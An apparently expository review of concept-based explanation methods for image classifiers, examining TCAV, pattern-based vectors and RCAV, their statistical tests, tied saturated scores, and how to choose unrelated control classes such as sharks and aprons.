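Their remedy is to reverse the regression. A classifier predicts the concept label from the activations, whereas a pattern-based vector comes from predicting each unit's activation from the label. If $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $t$ is the label, the vector's component for that unit is

$$h_j=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_j,t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)} .$$

For yes-or-no labels, this vector points in the same direction as the difference between the two groups' average activations, which Martin had recommended for its stability. In the example with stripes and light, the expected difference is $(1,0)$, because the light averages out. With 50 pictures in each group, each component would still have a standard error of about 0.15.

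To test whether pattern-based vectors are more accurate, Pahde and colleagues used pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and brightened X-rays of children's hands. They also used FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds whose parts can be swapped. The difference in activations within each pair gave the concept's true direction. The pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction than those of a standard linear classifier at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and for all three collections. The classifier, however, was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

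They then computed TCAV scores for ten classes of FunnyBirds. A single part defined each class, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible. The vectors taken from classifiers did not, although most of the classifiers were over 90% accurate on unseen pictures. For ResNet-18, all the vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible.

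These results are limited evidence about false positives because the networks had to use the concepts, so the test could reveal only missed effects. Measuring a score's distance from 0.5 also treats 0 and 1 as equally good, even though the part should count in favour of the class. Pahde and colleagues attribute the tie on ResNet-18 to sensitivity spread over the whole image. Saturation could also explain it, since only averaging and one linear layer follow that network's last block.

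A further experiment gives clearer evidence that the vector's direction matters. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a training set, so that networks learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They then trained the networks further, penalizing sensitivity along a timestamp vector. If the vector was accurate, this should have stopped the networks from relying on timestamps. The table shows accuracy on test pictures that all carried a timestamp.

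| Network | No correction | Best of four classifiers' vectors | Pattern-based vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gain was large for VGG16 and small or negligible for the others. Accuracy on pictures without timestamps changed little. When the researchers repeated the test with sticking plasters, which appear naturally in some of the photographs, all the vectors gave similar accuracy.

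Pattern-based vectors remove features unrelated to the concept, but they keep features that tend to accompany it, such as the grass under most horses. Pahde and colleagues proved that noise leaves the vector unchanged on average, but their proof assumes that the noise is independent of the concept label. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' test with random backgrounds, the accuracy of pattern-based vectors fell from 80% to 54%, much like that of ordinary classifiers. More training pictures did not help. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one exception barely changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to account for it.

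### Entangled concepts and conflicting layers

*Explaining Explainability* had already documented concept vectors that also encode concepts other than the one they are labelled with. It calls a vector entangled with a second concept if the activations of pictures showing that concept lie further along the vector than those of pictures without it. For instance, a vector for "red" might also point towards "triangle".

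To study this, the paper introduced Elements, a collection of synthetic images that each contain four coloured, textured shapes. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so the researchers know which properties define each class, and they can control which properties occur together. In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In another, only triangles could be red, though they could also have other colours. In a third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were.

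The vectors for red and triangle had no positive similarity in the first version and slight positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as separately trained vectors for a single concept. Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative cosine similarity, so the vector for red also meant "not blue" and "not green". A class that responded to green could therefore get a low score for red.

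Even the small similarity visibly affected TCAV. When all combinations were equally likely, only stripes and triangle had high scores for "striped triangles" at several layers. When only triangles could be red, red also had high scores, although colour was not part of the class definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. The paper concludes that the network probably did not use red and that the score was misleading.

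This is probably a false positive, but the network's accuracy does not prove it. Every red shape was a triangle, so the network could have used red as extra evidence for a triangle and still recognised triangles of other colours. Recolouring a striped triangle and measuring the change in the output would be a more direct test.

The paper also examined why vectors from different layers give conflicting scores. Let $f$ be the part of the network between two layers. A vector $v_1$ in the earlier layer and a vector $v_2$ in the later one have the same effect on every picture only if

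$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2$$

for all activations $a$. For a smooth function, this requires $f$ to be a linear function plus one that repeats exactly every time the activations move by $v_1$, which is unlikely in a real network. In an experiment with stripes on ResNet-50, even a later vector optimised to match the earlier one could not reproduce its effect exactly.

Across 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes, tests at different layers mostly gave the same result on whether a concept counted for or against a class. But in 14% of cases, the results at a quarter or more of the layers differed from the rest. In the test at one late layer, stripes counted in favour of tigers and leopards, while tests at earlier layers found no sensitivity to stripes. The stripe classifiers were over 96% accurate at every layer tested, so their accuracy was no reason to trust one layer over another.

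### How the negative examples change a vector

*Explaining Explainability* also tested the choice of negative examples on a network trained to recognise melanoma. Dermatologists look for features such as irregular streaks or irregular blood vessels, and experts had labelled each feature in a set of photographs as regular, irregular or absent. For each concept, the researchers trained 30 vectors with random photographs as negative examples, and others with photographs labelled "absent".

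With random negative examples, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using the "absent" photographs instead raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the vectors then often resembled those of their opposites. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular blood vessels, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. This pattern did not appear with random negative examples.

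The paper suggests that the shared negative examples caused the similarity. In terms of averages, one vector goes from "no vessels" to "regular vessels" and the other from "no vessels" to "irregular vessels". Both vectors include the change from no vessels to some vessels, and that change may outweigh the difference between regular and irregular. A high score for "irregular vessels" might then mean only that the network responds to visible vessels.

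The TCAV scores showed little sign of a problem. They were fairly consistent across layers with both kinds of negative examples, and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The paper nevertheless concludes that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful scores. A user who checked only whether the scores were plausible would probably have accepted them.

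Concepts unrelated to the disease were easier to detect, with accuracies of 80–90%, but their vectors also had problems. The vector for dark borders gave most of its weight to the top of the picture, so it may have represented only borders there. For rulers, the measured influence on the melanoma prediction was positive at one layer and negative at a later one, although the classifiers at those layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

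### What a striped vector may mean for an unrelated class

A "striped" vector may partly encode "texture photograph", because the concept pictures and the negative examples are framed differently. This is an inference that none of the experiments above tested directly for stripes, though it is consistent with Martin's classifier missing most of the zebras.

If the inference is right, one can work out the effect on a class that ignores stripes. Suppose the vector is $v=\alpha c+\beta d$, where $c$ is the direction for stripes and $d$ is a perpendicular direction for texture photographs. The sensitivity of class $k$ is

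$$\nabla h_{l,k}\cdot v=\alpha\,\nabla h_{l,k}\cdot c+\beta\,\nabla h_{l,k}\cdot d .$$

For a class that does not use stripes, the first term is zero, so the sign depends only on the second. Even if the vector has a cosine of 0.99 with the true stripe direction, $\beta$ is about 0.14. If every picture of the class responds positively to $d$, the TCAV score is 1.

If the network responds strongly to zebras' stripes, the first term would dominate and the same impurity would matter much less. An unrelated class is therefore especially likely to reveal a small error in the vector. A false positive there shows that the vector or the test is unreliable for that class, but it does not prove the zebra result wrong.

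A researcher could test whether the striped vector has captured the framing of texture photographs by replacing the random negative examples with flat textures that have no stripes, such as dots or mesh. Both groups would then be texture photographs, so the new vector should capture less of the framing. If an unrelated class had a significant score with the original vector but not with the new one, framing would be a likely cause. Similar scores for striped, dotted and meshed vectors on the same class would also suggest a shared feature. It would be best to compare scores at a layer where they do not saturate.

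## The ImageNet test with textures on sharks and colours on aprons

Pfau and colleagues used unrelated classes to compare TCAV with their own variant, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). In their ImageNet tests, TCAV produced a false positive every time, while RCAV produced none after they corrected for the number of tests. This difference rests on few tests, and some of it may come from how the software treats tied scores.

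### The design

Pfau and colleagues used GoogLeNet. They took pictures for the texture concepts from Broden, a public collection of labelled images, and used single-colour patches with random noise added for the colour concepts. Many TCAV users draw on Broden, including Captum's *TCAV Image*, which gets its striped, zigzagged and dotted pictures there.

The ImageNet test used textures as concepts for the class "great white shark" and colours for the class "apron". A shark's skin is fairly plain and an apron can be any colour, so neither kind of concept should help the network much in recognising the class, although the network may not behave as people expect. For each concept, vectors were trained at five layers, and the score at each layer was tested for significance. Every significant result, in either direction, counted as a false positive.

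How hard the shark test was depends on what the textures were contrasted with. Kim and colleagues had used "relative" vectors in many of their experiments. To get a vector for stripes, they took dotted and meshed textures as the negative examples instead of random photographs. The code that Pfau and colleagues released on GitHub is similar, with the pictures of all the other concepts in the collection serving as negative examples for each concept. If they did the same for ImageNet, the texture vectors would have picked up little of the framing of texture photographs, and the sharks would have been an easier test than they would be for a user who trains stripes against random photographs.

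### A step of finite length

Instead of taking a derivative, RCAV moves the activations a fixed distance $\alpha$ along the concept vector and runs the rest of the network again. Write $g_{l,k}(a)$ for the probability that the network gives class $k$ when the activations at layer $l$ are $a$. For picture $x$ and a concept vector $v_C^l$ of length one, the change is

$$D_{C,k,l}(x)=g_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\alpha v_C^l\big)-g_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big).$$

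The RCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this change is positive. As with TCAV, 0.5 is the reference value.

The two scores can disagree when the later layers are non-linear. Suppose a layer has one unit with activation $a$, and the output for a class is $a-a^2/4$. A picture with $a=1$ has an output of 0.75 and a derivative of 0.5, so TCAV counts the concept in favour of the class. A step of 4 raises the activation to 5 and lowers the output to $-1.25$, so a method that takes the whole step counts the concept against the class. Any step shorter than 2 would give the same sign as TCAV. The user therefore has to choose the length of the finite step, and no length is obviously correct.

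The default step size in the released code is 10. The published example by Pfau and colleagues uses a different network, Inception v3, and a layer with $768\times17\times17$, or 221,952, units. A step of 10 spread evenly over all of them would change each activation by about 0.02. Whether this is a large change depends on how much the activations normally vary, which differs between layers.

There is a further difference in the code. For TCAV it follows the raw output of the class, and for RCAV it follows the probability. A class can lose probability without any change in its own raw output, simply because a rival gains. Imagine a shark picture to which the network gives a probability of 0.90, with 0.05 each for two other classes. A step leaves the shark's raw output alone, raises one rival's by 2 and lowers the other's by 2. The shark's probability becomes

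$$\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.05e^{2}+0.05e^{-2}}\approx 0.71 .$$

A step in the opposite direction has the same result, because the rivals swap roles. So the picture counts against the concept for both the vector and its reverse.

With TCAV, meaningless vectors score about 0.5 on average because reversing a vector reverses the sign of each sensitivity. The example shows that this no longer holds when the score uses changes in probability after a finite step. If the network already predicts a class with confidence, most steps in an arbitrary direction might lower that class's probability, and longer steps should do so more often. Meaningless vectors would then tend to have RCAV scores below 0.5, perhaps far below. This affects the significance test, which measures how far scores lie from 0.5.

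### The permutation test

Pfau and colleagues replaced the t-test with a permutation test. The user trains one vector on the correctly labelled pictures and computes its score $T$. Then the user shuffles the labels, so that chance decides which pictures count as showing the concept, trains a new vector on the shuffled labels and computes its score. After $N$ shuffles there are $N$ scores, $T_1,\dots,T_N$, and they form the null distribution. The p-value is the share of them that lie at least as far from 0.5 as the real score:

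$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big\{|T_n-0.5|\ge|T-0.5|\big\},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The default is 500 shuffles.

Suppose stripes score 0.86 for sharks. If 40 of the 500 shuffled vectors score 0.86 or more, or 0.14 or less, the p-value is 0.08 and the result is not significant at the 5% level. To pass the permutation test, a score must be unusual compared with the scores of vectors trained on the same pictures, while the t-test requires only a stable average.

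More repetitions therefore do not make the permutation test easier to pass. Running 5,000 shuffles instead of 500 would give a more precise estimate of the share of shuffled vectors that beat the real one, but the share would stay about the same. More pictures do not narrow the null distribution much either. The difference between two shuffled groups shrinks as the collection grows, but the user rescales every vector to the same length, so only its direction matters, and that remains random. If meaningless vectors often score 0.1 or 0.9 in a layer, they will still do so with ten times as many pictures.

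Shuffling the labels changes little else. The null vectors come from the same pictures, layer and kind of linear classifier, with the same number of positive and negative labels, and the user scores them on the same shark pictures. If a peculiarity of the network or the shark pictures gives most vectors an extreme score, the null distribution will contain extreme scores too. The t-test compares with a fixed value, so it doesn't account for such peculiarities.

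Shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the contents of the pictures, including stripes, brightness, framing and anything else that the striped pictures share. The null hypothesis is that the label is unrelated to the activations. If the striped pictures are also brighter, and the shark output responds to brightness, the real vector can have a far more extreme score than the shuffled ones. The test would then correctly reject its null hypothesis, but the user would wrongly conclude that the network uses stripes to recognise sharks.

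Some of the shared features remain in the null distribution. If a user shuffles the labels of 50 striped and 50 other pictures, the group now labelled "striped" will contain 25 truly striped pictures on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The shares of striped pictures in the two groups therefore typically differ by about 10 percentage points, compared with 100 before the shuffle. A vector between the group averages keeps roughly a tenth of the original difference in brightness, in either direction, mixed with much more noise. This can widen the null distribution a little, but it does not separate a vector for stripes from one for brightness.

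The negative-control class can catch false positives that the permutation test misses. If the texture vectors had carried a feature that strongly affects the shark output, RCAV should have produced significant results for sharks, no matter how well its null distribution accounted for noise.

### The results

Pfau and colleagues report false-positive rates with and without a correction for multiple tests.

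| Concepts and class | Method | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures on great white shark | RCAV | 13% | 0% |
| Textures on great white shark | TCAV | 100% | 100% |
| Colours on apron | RCAV | 5% | 0% |
| Colours on apron | TCAV | 100% | 100% |

TCAV with its t-test marked every texture as significant for the shark class at every layer, and every colour as significant for the apron class. A correction can only remove significant results, so if the rate was 100% after correction, it must also have been 100% before. This fits the t-test's tendency to pick up any steady deviation from 0.5.

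Kim and colleagues varied only the negative examples between runs of the t-test. The code released by Pfau and colleagues redraws both the concept pictures and the negative examples in every run, with replacement, from one fixed collection. The concept pictures therefore add to the scatter, which should make the test slightly harder to pass. But all 500 runs share that collection, so they are still not independent evidence.

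RCAV differs from TCAV in both its score and its test, so Pfau and colleagues also ran an ablation that paired each score with each of three tests. They used the textures and the shark class, and did not apply the correction.

| Significance test | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with uniform random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test against 0.5 | 93% | 100% |

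Changing the test has a larger effect than changing the score. Replacing only TCAV's t-test with the permutation test lowers the rate from 100% to 60%, while replacing only its score with the RCAV score lowers it to 93%. Making both changes lowers it to 13%. The RCAV score therefore lowers the rate by only 7 percentage points with the t-test but by 47 with the permutation test, which compares scores with a realistic spread.

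One way to split the improvement between the two changes is to average over the orders in which a user could make them. The change of test contributes 40 points if made first and 80 if made second, for an average of 60. The change of score contributes 7 or 47, for an average of 27. By this measure, about two thirds of the improvement comes from the permutation test. A user who kept the ordinary TCAV score and changed only the test would still have had false positives in more than half of the cases.

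If the ImageNet experiment used the released code, the RCAV column differs from the TCAV column in the finite step, the use of probabilities instead of raw outputs, and the treatment of ties. Any of these may explain the improvement from 60% to 13%. An ablation with a finite step on the raw output, and another with a derivative of the probability, would separate the effects of the step and the probability.

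The middle row shows results for a null distribution that takes less computation. Instead of shuffling labels and retraining, the user draws random vectors, with every direction in activation space equally likely. With either score, this gave more false positives than shuffling. A likely reason is that activations do not spread evenly in all directions. Training builds a vector from the activations of real pictures, so even with shuffled labels the vector tends to lie along directions in which pictures differ a lot, where the network may respond consistently to many pictures. A random vector points mostly along directions in which pictures barely differ, so its score can be moderate, and almost any trained vector looks unusual by comparison.

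The ablation does not seem to include the t-test that many later users prefer, which compares a concept's scores with those of random vectors. In *Explaining Explainability*, those vectors come from pairs of random picture sets, and a concept passes if Welch's t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. Ten random sets give 45 pairs, but the resulting vectors are not independent because they reuse the same pictures. The 100% rate comes from the test against 0.5, so quoting it for Welch's test would require running the experiment.

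### What so few tests can establish

Pfau and colleagues do not state how many tests lie behind the percentages, but they name three textures, four colours and five layers, which implies 15 texture tests and 20 colour tests. The texture percentages all fit a total of 15 (13% is 2, 40% is 6, 60% is 9, 80% is 12 and 93% is 14). For the colours, 5% is 1 of 20. Multiples of these totals would also fit, but they would require repetitions that the paper does not mention.

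With 15 tests, a rate of 0% is compatible with a fairly high true rate. If each test independently has a probability $q$ of giving a false positive, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tests is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $q$ that the result does not rule out at the one-sided 95% level:

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Independent tests without a false positive | Highest true rate not ruled out |
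|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 35 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |

The 15 texture tests are thus consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 18%, and the 20 colour tests with a rate of up to about 14%. Pooling them lowers the limit to 8%, but this assumes that textures on sharks and colours on aprons have the same rate. Showing that the true rate is below 5% would require 59 independent tests without a false positive.

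These tests are not independent. All 15 texture tests use one network and one set of shark pictures, and each texture supplies the same photographs at all five layers. If the results for a texture were the same at every layer, there would effectively be only three tests, and the limit would be 63%. The right limit for the textures is presumably between 18% and 63%.

The textures may also depend on one another. If the negative examples for each texture are the other two, the three groups are equally large, and the vectors are differences between averages, then the three vectors at a layer are

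$$\bar x_1-\tfrac12(\bar x_2+\bar x_3),\qquad \bar x_2-\tfrac12(\bar x_1+\bar x_3),\qquad \bar x_3-\tfrac12(\bar x_1+\bar x_2),$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the average activation for texture $i$. They add up to zero, and so do the sensitivities of any picture to them. If a picture has positive sensitivity to two of the textures, it must have negative sensitivity to the third. The released code trains a classifier instead of subtracting averages, so this would hold only roughly, but it would still tie the results together.

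The uncorrected rates for RCAV are just as uncertain. Again assuming the tests are independent, two false positives in 15 tests give a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 40%, and one in 20 gives an interval from 0.1% to 25%. A method with a true rate of exactly 5% would produce two or more false positives in 15 tests about 17% of the time. RCAV's 13% on textures is therefore too imprecise to establish whether its true rate exceeds the nominal 5%.

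The comparison between the methods is more secure. TCAV's 15 false positives in 15 tests imply a true false-positive rate of at least 82% at the one-sided 95% confidence level. Without the t-test, the TCAV score gave nine false positives and the RCAV score two, a difference with a p-value of about 0.02 in Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions. Dependence between the tests weakens both figures, though hardly enough to change the conclusion about TCAV's t-test. The advantage of shuffled labels over random vectors is less certain. For RCAV, shuffled labels gave two false positives and random vectors six, a difference with a p-value of about 0.2.

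### What the correction does

The code that Pfau and colleagues released applies a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the 5% threshold to about 0.0033 for 15 tests and 0.0025 for 20.

With 500 shuffles, p-values move in steps of 0.002. If one shuffled vector scores as far from 0.5 as the real vector, the p-value is 0.002, which is below both thresholds. A second such match raises it to 0.004, which is above both. After correction, a concept is therefore significant only if there is at most one match. The code can stop at the second match, because the result can no longer be significant. If the first two shuffled vectors both match, the code runs 2 shuffles instead of 500, which agrees with the 250-fold best-case speed-up that Pfau and colleagues report.

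Zero false positives at this threshold is a modest achievement. If the concept labels were unrelated to the activations, the real vector would be like any of the 500 shuffled ones, and the chance that at most one of them matched it would be no more than 2 in 501, or 0.4%. The chance of any false positive would then be at most 6% over 15 tests and 8% over 20. So if noise were the only source of error, any properly built permutation test would very probably show 0% here.

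Real texture pictures differ from their negative examples, so the experiment provides information about them that the guarantee does not. A strong shared feature to which the shark class responds could have produced scores more extreme than those of all 500 shuffled vectors. None of the 15 tests detected one. But only a very strong feature would have passed the corrected threshold, and weaker contamination could explain the two false positives before correction as easily as chance could.

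The correction also makes real effects harder to find. Even a concept that the class depends on must beat 499 of 500 shuffled vectors, and in some layers no score can do that.

### Tied scores can decide the outcome

The difficulty arises with saturated scores of 0 or 1, which are common when only linear steps follow the layer. Both scores lie 0.5 from the reference value, the greatest distance possible. If the real vector scores 1 and all 500 shuffled vectors score 0 or 1, every shuffled vector ties with the real one.

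The p-value then depends on whether the software counts ties. If it counts shuffled scores at least as far from 0.5 as the real score, all 500 qualify, the p-value is 1, and the test can never reject. If it counts only scores further away, none qualifies, the p-value is 0, and the test always rejects. Either way, the result is the same for every concept and class, including stripes on zebras and stripes on sharks.

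The problem can appear even when only some of the shuffled scores are saturated. The table shows the p-values in this case for a real score of exactly 1.

| Shuffled vectors that score exactly 0 or 1 | p-value if ties count | p-value if ties do not count |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 500 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 300 of 500 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 20 of 500 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0 of 500 | 0 | 0 |

If ties do not count, a saturated score has a p-value of 0, so it is significant whatever the null distribution looks like and survives any correction for multiple tests. The column in which ties count is the correct one, because a permutation test measures how often chance produces a result at least as extreme as the real one. But a p-value of 1 in a fully saturated layer is not evidence that the class ignores the concept, because the score cannot show a difference there.

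In the code released by Pfau and colleagues, the RCAV routine counts ties but the TCAV routine does not, including when a user tests TCAV against random vectors. In a saturated layer, TCAV would therefore always give a false positive and RCAV never could. Both rules favour RCAV in a test that counts only false positives.

This could matter for two of the three rows in the ablation. TCAV's 60% with the permutation test and 80% with random vectors might be lower, perhaps much lower, if ties had counted. RCAV's 13% might be higher if ties could not have masked its score. The t-test row does not involve ties, so the finding that TCAV's usual test failed every time stands.

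It is unknown whether the ImageNet experiment was affected. The script in the repository reproduces a figure from a benchmark that adds textures to Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, and there is no script for the sharks and aprons. Pfau and colleagues discuss saturation in an appendix, so they knew that scores could reach the limits. The ImageNet experiment may have used a different version of the code, or layers early enough for ties to be rare. Anyone with the individual scores for the real and shuffled vectors could settle the question by recomputing the p-values under either rule.

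The finite step makes this harder to judge for RCAV. If moving in almost any direction lowers the shark's probability, many shuffled vectors will score at or near 0. Scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so a texture that raised the shark's probability in every picture would tie with shuffled vectors that lowered it in every picture, and RCAV would fail to detect a real effect. Measuring distance from the average shuffled score instead of from 0.5 would avoid this mistake.

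### Zebras and later networks

The shark and apron results need a positive control. Pfau and colleagues also applied RCAV to ImageNet classes familiar from earlier work on TCAV, including zebras. These replications can show whether RCAV agrees with what people expect, but the right answers are unknown. If RCAV found no effect where TCAV had found one, it might have avoided a false positive or missed a real dependence, so one cannot calculate a rate of missed effects from such cases. To measure that rate, they used data sets they had built so that the right answer was known.

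The shark and apron test would be easy to repeat on newer networks because it needs only public pictures and a trained classifier. Extra classes would also quickly add to the 35 tests. But there does not seem to be a published replication on GoogLeNet or any later network, so the rates of 0% and 100% come from one network from 2014, two classes and seven concepts.

The nearest recent evidence is from *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which applied TCAV to skin-cancer classifiers built on more recent networks, including one trained on shuffled diagnoses as a control. TCAV failed that control. Its largest effect there was more than 80% of the typical largest effect in the real melanoma classifiers, and the study's limit was 25%. As with the sharks and aprons, TCAV found an effect where there should have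 been none. But the figures cannot be compared, because the control was an unrelated model instead of an unrelated class, and the criterion was the size of the effect instead of its significance.

When Rahman and colleagues ran the Captum version of TCAV with its default settings on 13 classifiers, 95.8% of the scores were saturated at exactly 0 or 1, which suggests that ties would be a serious problem in a replication. If shuffled vectors saturated equally often, a permutation test on a saturated score would give a p-value of about 0.96 if ties were counted and 0 if they weren't. Anyone replicating the test would have to report how they treat ties, and would preferably use layers where most scores fall strictly between 0 and 1.

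## How to choose an unrelated class

The shark and apron results count as false positives only if GoogLeNet does not use textures to recognise sharks or colours to recognise aprons. Pfau and colleagues relied on intuition for this assumption. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they look for an outcome that a drug cannot affect, and much of their guidance also applies to classifiers.

### What makes a class a valid control

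Suppose researchers want to know whether flu vaccination lowers the death rate among older people. Healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated, which would make the vaccine look more effective than it is. To check for this bias, the researchers can compare how often vaccinated and unvaccinated people are injured in accidents. Good health can help prevent accidents and the vaccine cannot, so a lower injury rate among the vaccinated would point to bias.

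Injuries work as a control here because the suspected bias affects them but the vaccine does not. Lipsitch and colleagues require both properties in a control. In TCAV, the concept corresponds to the vaccine, and the network's output for a class corresponds to the death rate. The table applies both conditions to a test of stripes, with zebras as the class of interest.

| | The concept has no effect | The same errors can occur |
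|---|---|---|
| Concept | Adding stripes to a picture, and changing nothing else, leaves the output for the control class as it was. | The vectors are the same ones that the researcher uses for zebras. |
| Class | The object and its usual surroundings have no stripes, and the network does not use stripes to rule the class out. | The output for the class responds to whatever else the vector may contain, such as framing. |
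| Model | This holds for the network under test, whatever people think of the class. | The layer, the number of pictures and runs, and the significance test are the same as for zebras. |

A researcher can meet most of the requirements in the right-hand column by keeping the procedure unchanged. To meet the one for the class, the researcher must name the suspected error before choosing a control. Epidemiologists often skip this step. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, in which 43.5% of the papers did not specify the type of bias being tested for and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it. Pfau and colleagues likewise explain why sharks and aprons should show no effect, but not why they should share the suspected error.

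Even with a well-chosen control, a non-significant result may have other explanations. Bots and colleagues mention low statistical power and biases that cancel each other out. For example, a vector for "striped" might contain both "close-up", which raises the output for a class, and "high contrast", which lowers it.

Whether a concept has no effect also depends on how the prediction is measured. RCAV uses the class probability, which can fall simply because another class's probability rises. If stripes raised the probability of zebra from 0.0001 to 0.002 in a shark picture, the shark probability might fall from 0.95 to 0.948. RCAV's score is based only on the sign of the change, so if this happened in every shark picture, stripes would get the most negative score possible for sharks. Strictly speaking, stripes affect every class probability in a network that uses them to recognise zebras.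 A researcher can instead measure the raw output, or treat effects below a set size as zero. Bots and colleagues advise deciding beforehand what to treat as a null result.

### The label-order rule

Pfau and colleagues say that each of their controls is the first class in ImageNet's label order that seems unrelated to the concept, and they recommend this rule for any classifier with several classes. In the order that most software uses, great white shark, the control for textures, comes third, after tench and goldfish, so they had to reject only two classes. Apron, the control for colour, comes 412th. If they followed the rule strictly, they must have judged colour relevant to all 411 classes before it, but they do not list these judgements in the paper.

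Many of the classes listed before apron are easy to defend as related to colour. Roughly the first 400 are living things, and colour helps to tell many birds, snakes and butterflies apart. The great white shark must also have counted as related to colour, perhaps because of the blue water around it. The list then continues alphabetically through manufactured objects, where the reasoning is harder to reconstruct. Accordion and analog clock both come before apron, and it is not obvious why colour should matter more to a clock than to an apron. Aprons were already a familiar example because Kim and colleagues had linked them to the concept "female", but Pfau and colleagues do not give this as a reason for choosing the class.

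A fixed order stops researchers from trying classes until one gives the result they want. Suppose a method gives at least one false positive on half of all unrelated classes. If the results for different classes were independent, a researcher who tested ten unrelated classes and reported only the best would have a 99.9% chance of finding one with no false positives.

The order gives this protection only if the researcher judges relatedness before seeing the scores. Otherwise, the researcher could reject any class with an inconvenient score as related to the concept. Nothing suggests that Pfau and colleagues did this, but readers could have checked if the paper had listed the rejected classes with reasons.

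The order also affects which kind of class the rule selects. ImageNet's list begins with fish, so a researcher who stops early will usually choose a fish. A random order from a published seed would offer the same protection and give every unrelated class an equal chance of being selected.

### Are sharks and aprons really unrelated?

A shark's smooth skin and the open water around it are textures too, and a network may use them. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed ImageNet networks pictures of one object's outline with another's surface, such as a cat with elephant skin. The networks usually named the object that matched the surface, which suggested that they relied mainly on texture. Tom Burgert and colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2025. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately instead of making them conflict, and found that such networks relied mostly on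 local shape. Neither result settles how GoogLeNet recognises sharks, but it is unsafe to assume that texture plays no part.

Aprons can be any colour, but some colours may be more common than others in ImageNet's photographs of them. If many of the aprons were blue, for example, the network could have learned to treat blue as weak evidence for an apron.

Stripes might also lower the shark output, because sharks are plain. Pfau and colleagues would have counted a correct finding of this negative influence as an error.

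This objection is less serious if Pfau and colleagues used the other textures as negative examples for each texture, as in their general method. The striped vector should then contain little of the difference between patterned and plain surfaces, so the plainness of sharks should not matter much. For the same reason, a preference for white aprons should have little effect on a vector that contrasts red with green, blue and yellow. A real dependence would have to distinguish between the patterns or between the colours. TCAV reported a dependence on every texture and every colour at all five layers, which is hard to believe.

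If some of these dependences are real, though, TCAV's results for those pairs would be correct, and RCAV would have missed real effects. Pfau and colleagues claim only that an interaction seemed unlikely. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a warning about TCAV, but a weaker defence of the exact rates, because calculating a false-positive rate requires knowing which pairs have no real dependence.

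### One control class or many

Wrongly judging one class to be unrelated matters less when there are many control classes. *Method Validity*, a handbook chapter from OHDSI, a research network that studies health records, defines negative controls as exposure–outcome pairs in which the exposure is believed to have no causal effect on the outcome. The equivalent for TCAV is a list of concept–class pairs.

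Bots and colleagues describe how epidemiologists use such lists to build an empirical null distribution. They estimate an effect for every control pair, fit a normal curve to the estimates, and judge the effect of interest against that curve instead of against zero. The original studies used 37, 67 and 50 controls. For TCAV, let $\mu$ and $\tau$ be the mean and standard deviation of the control classes' average scores, after allowing for sampling error, and let $\bar T$ be the average score of the class of interest, with standard error $s/\sqrt n$. The test statistic becomes

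$$z=\frac{\bar T-\mu}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2/n}} .$$

Suppose stripes average 0.52 across the control classes, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and 0.60 for some other class, with a standard error of 0.01. The 0.60 would be highly significant under the usual t-test, because it is ten standard errors above 0.5. Compared with the control classes, its $z$ is only 0.66, since many unrelated classes score as high. An average of 0.90 for zebras, with the same standard error, would give a $z$ of 3.2. The normal curve fits poorly where many scores saturate, so ranking the classes would be safer there. Bots and colleagues warn that this calibration increases the risk of missing real effects, and that it fails if the controls do not reflect the biases in the comparison of interest.

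The largest published sweep across classes, by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, nearly provides such a distribution. They scored the concept "dog" for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on ResNet-50. They counted 117 of these classes as dog breeds, which scored about 70%. They expected irrelevant classes to score close to 50%, and most did, although scores rose visibly for primates. Vectors trained by different methods gave similar patterns, but one method's scores could be slightly higher or lower than another's across all classes. With a single control class, a researcher could not tell such a general shift from an effect specific to that class.

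The researchers did not count false positives in the sweep, because they did not test each class for significance. They interpreted moving averages over neighbouring classes, in which opposite errors can cancel out. If half of the irrelevant classes scored 0.8 and the other half 0.2, the average would still be 0.5. Bots and colleagues raise the same concern about pooling several negative controls.

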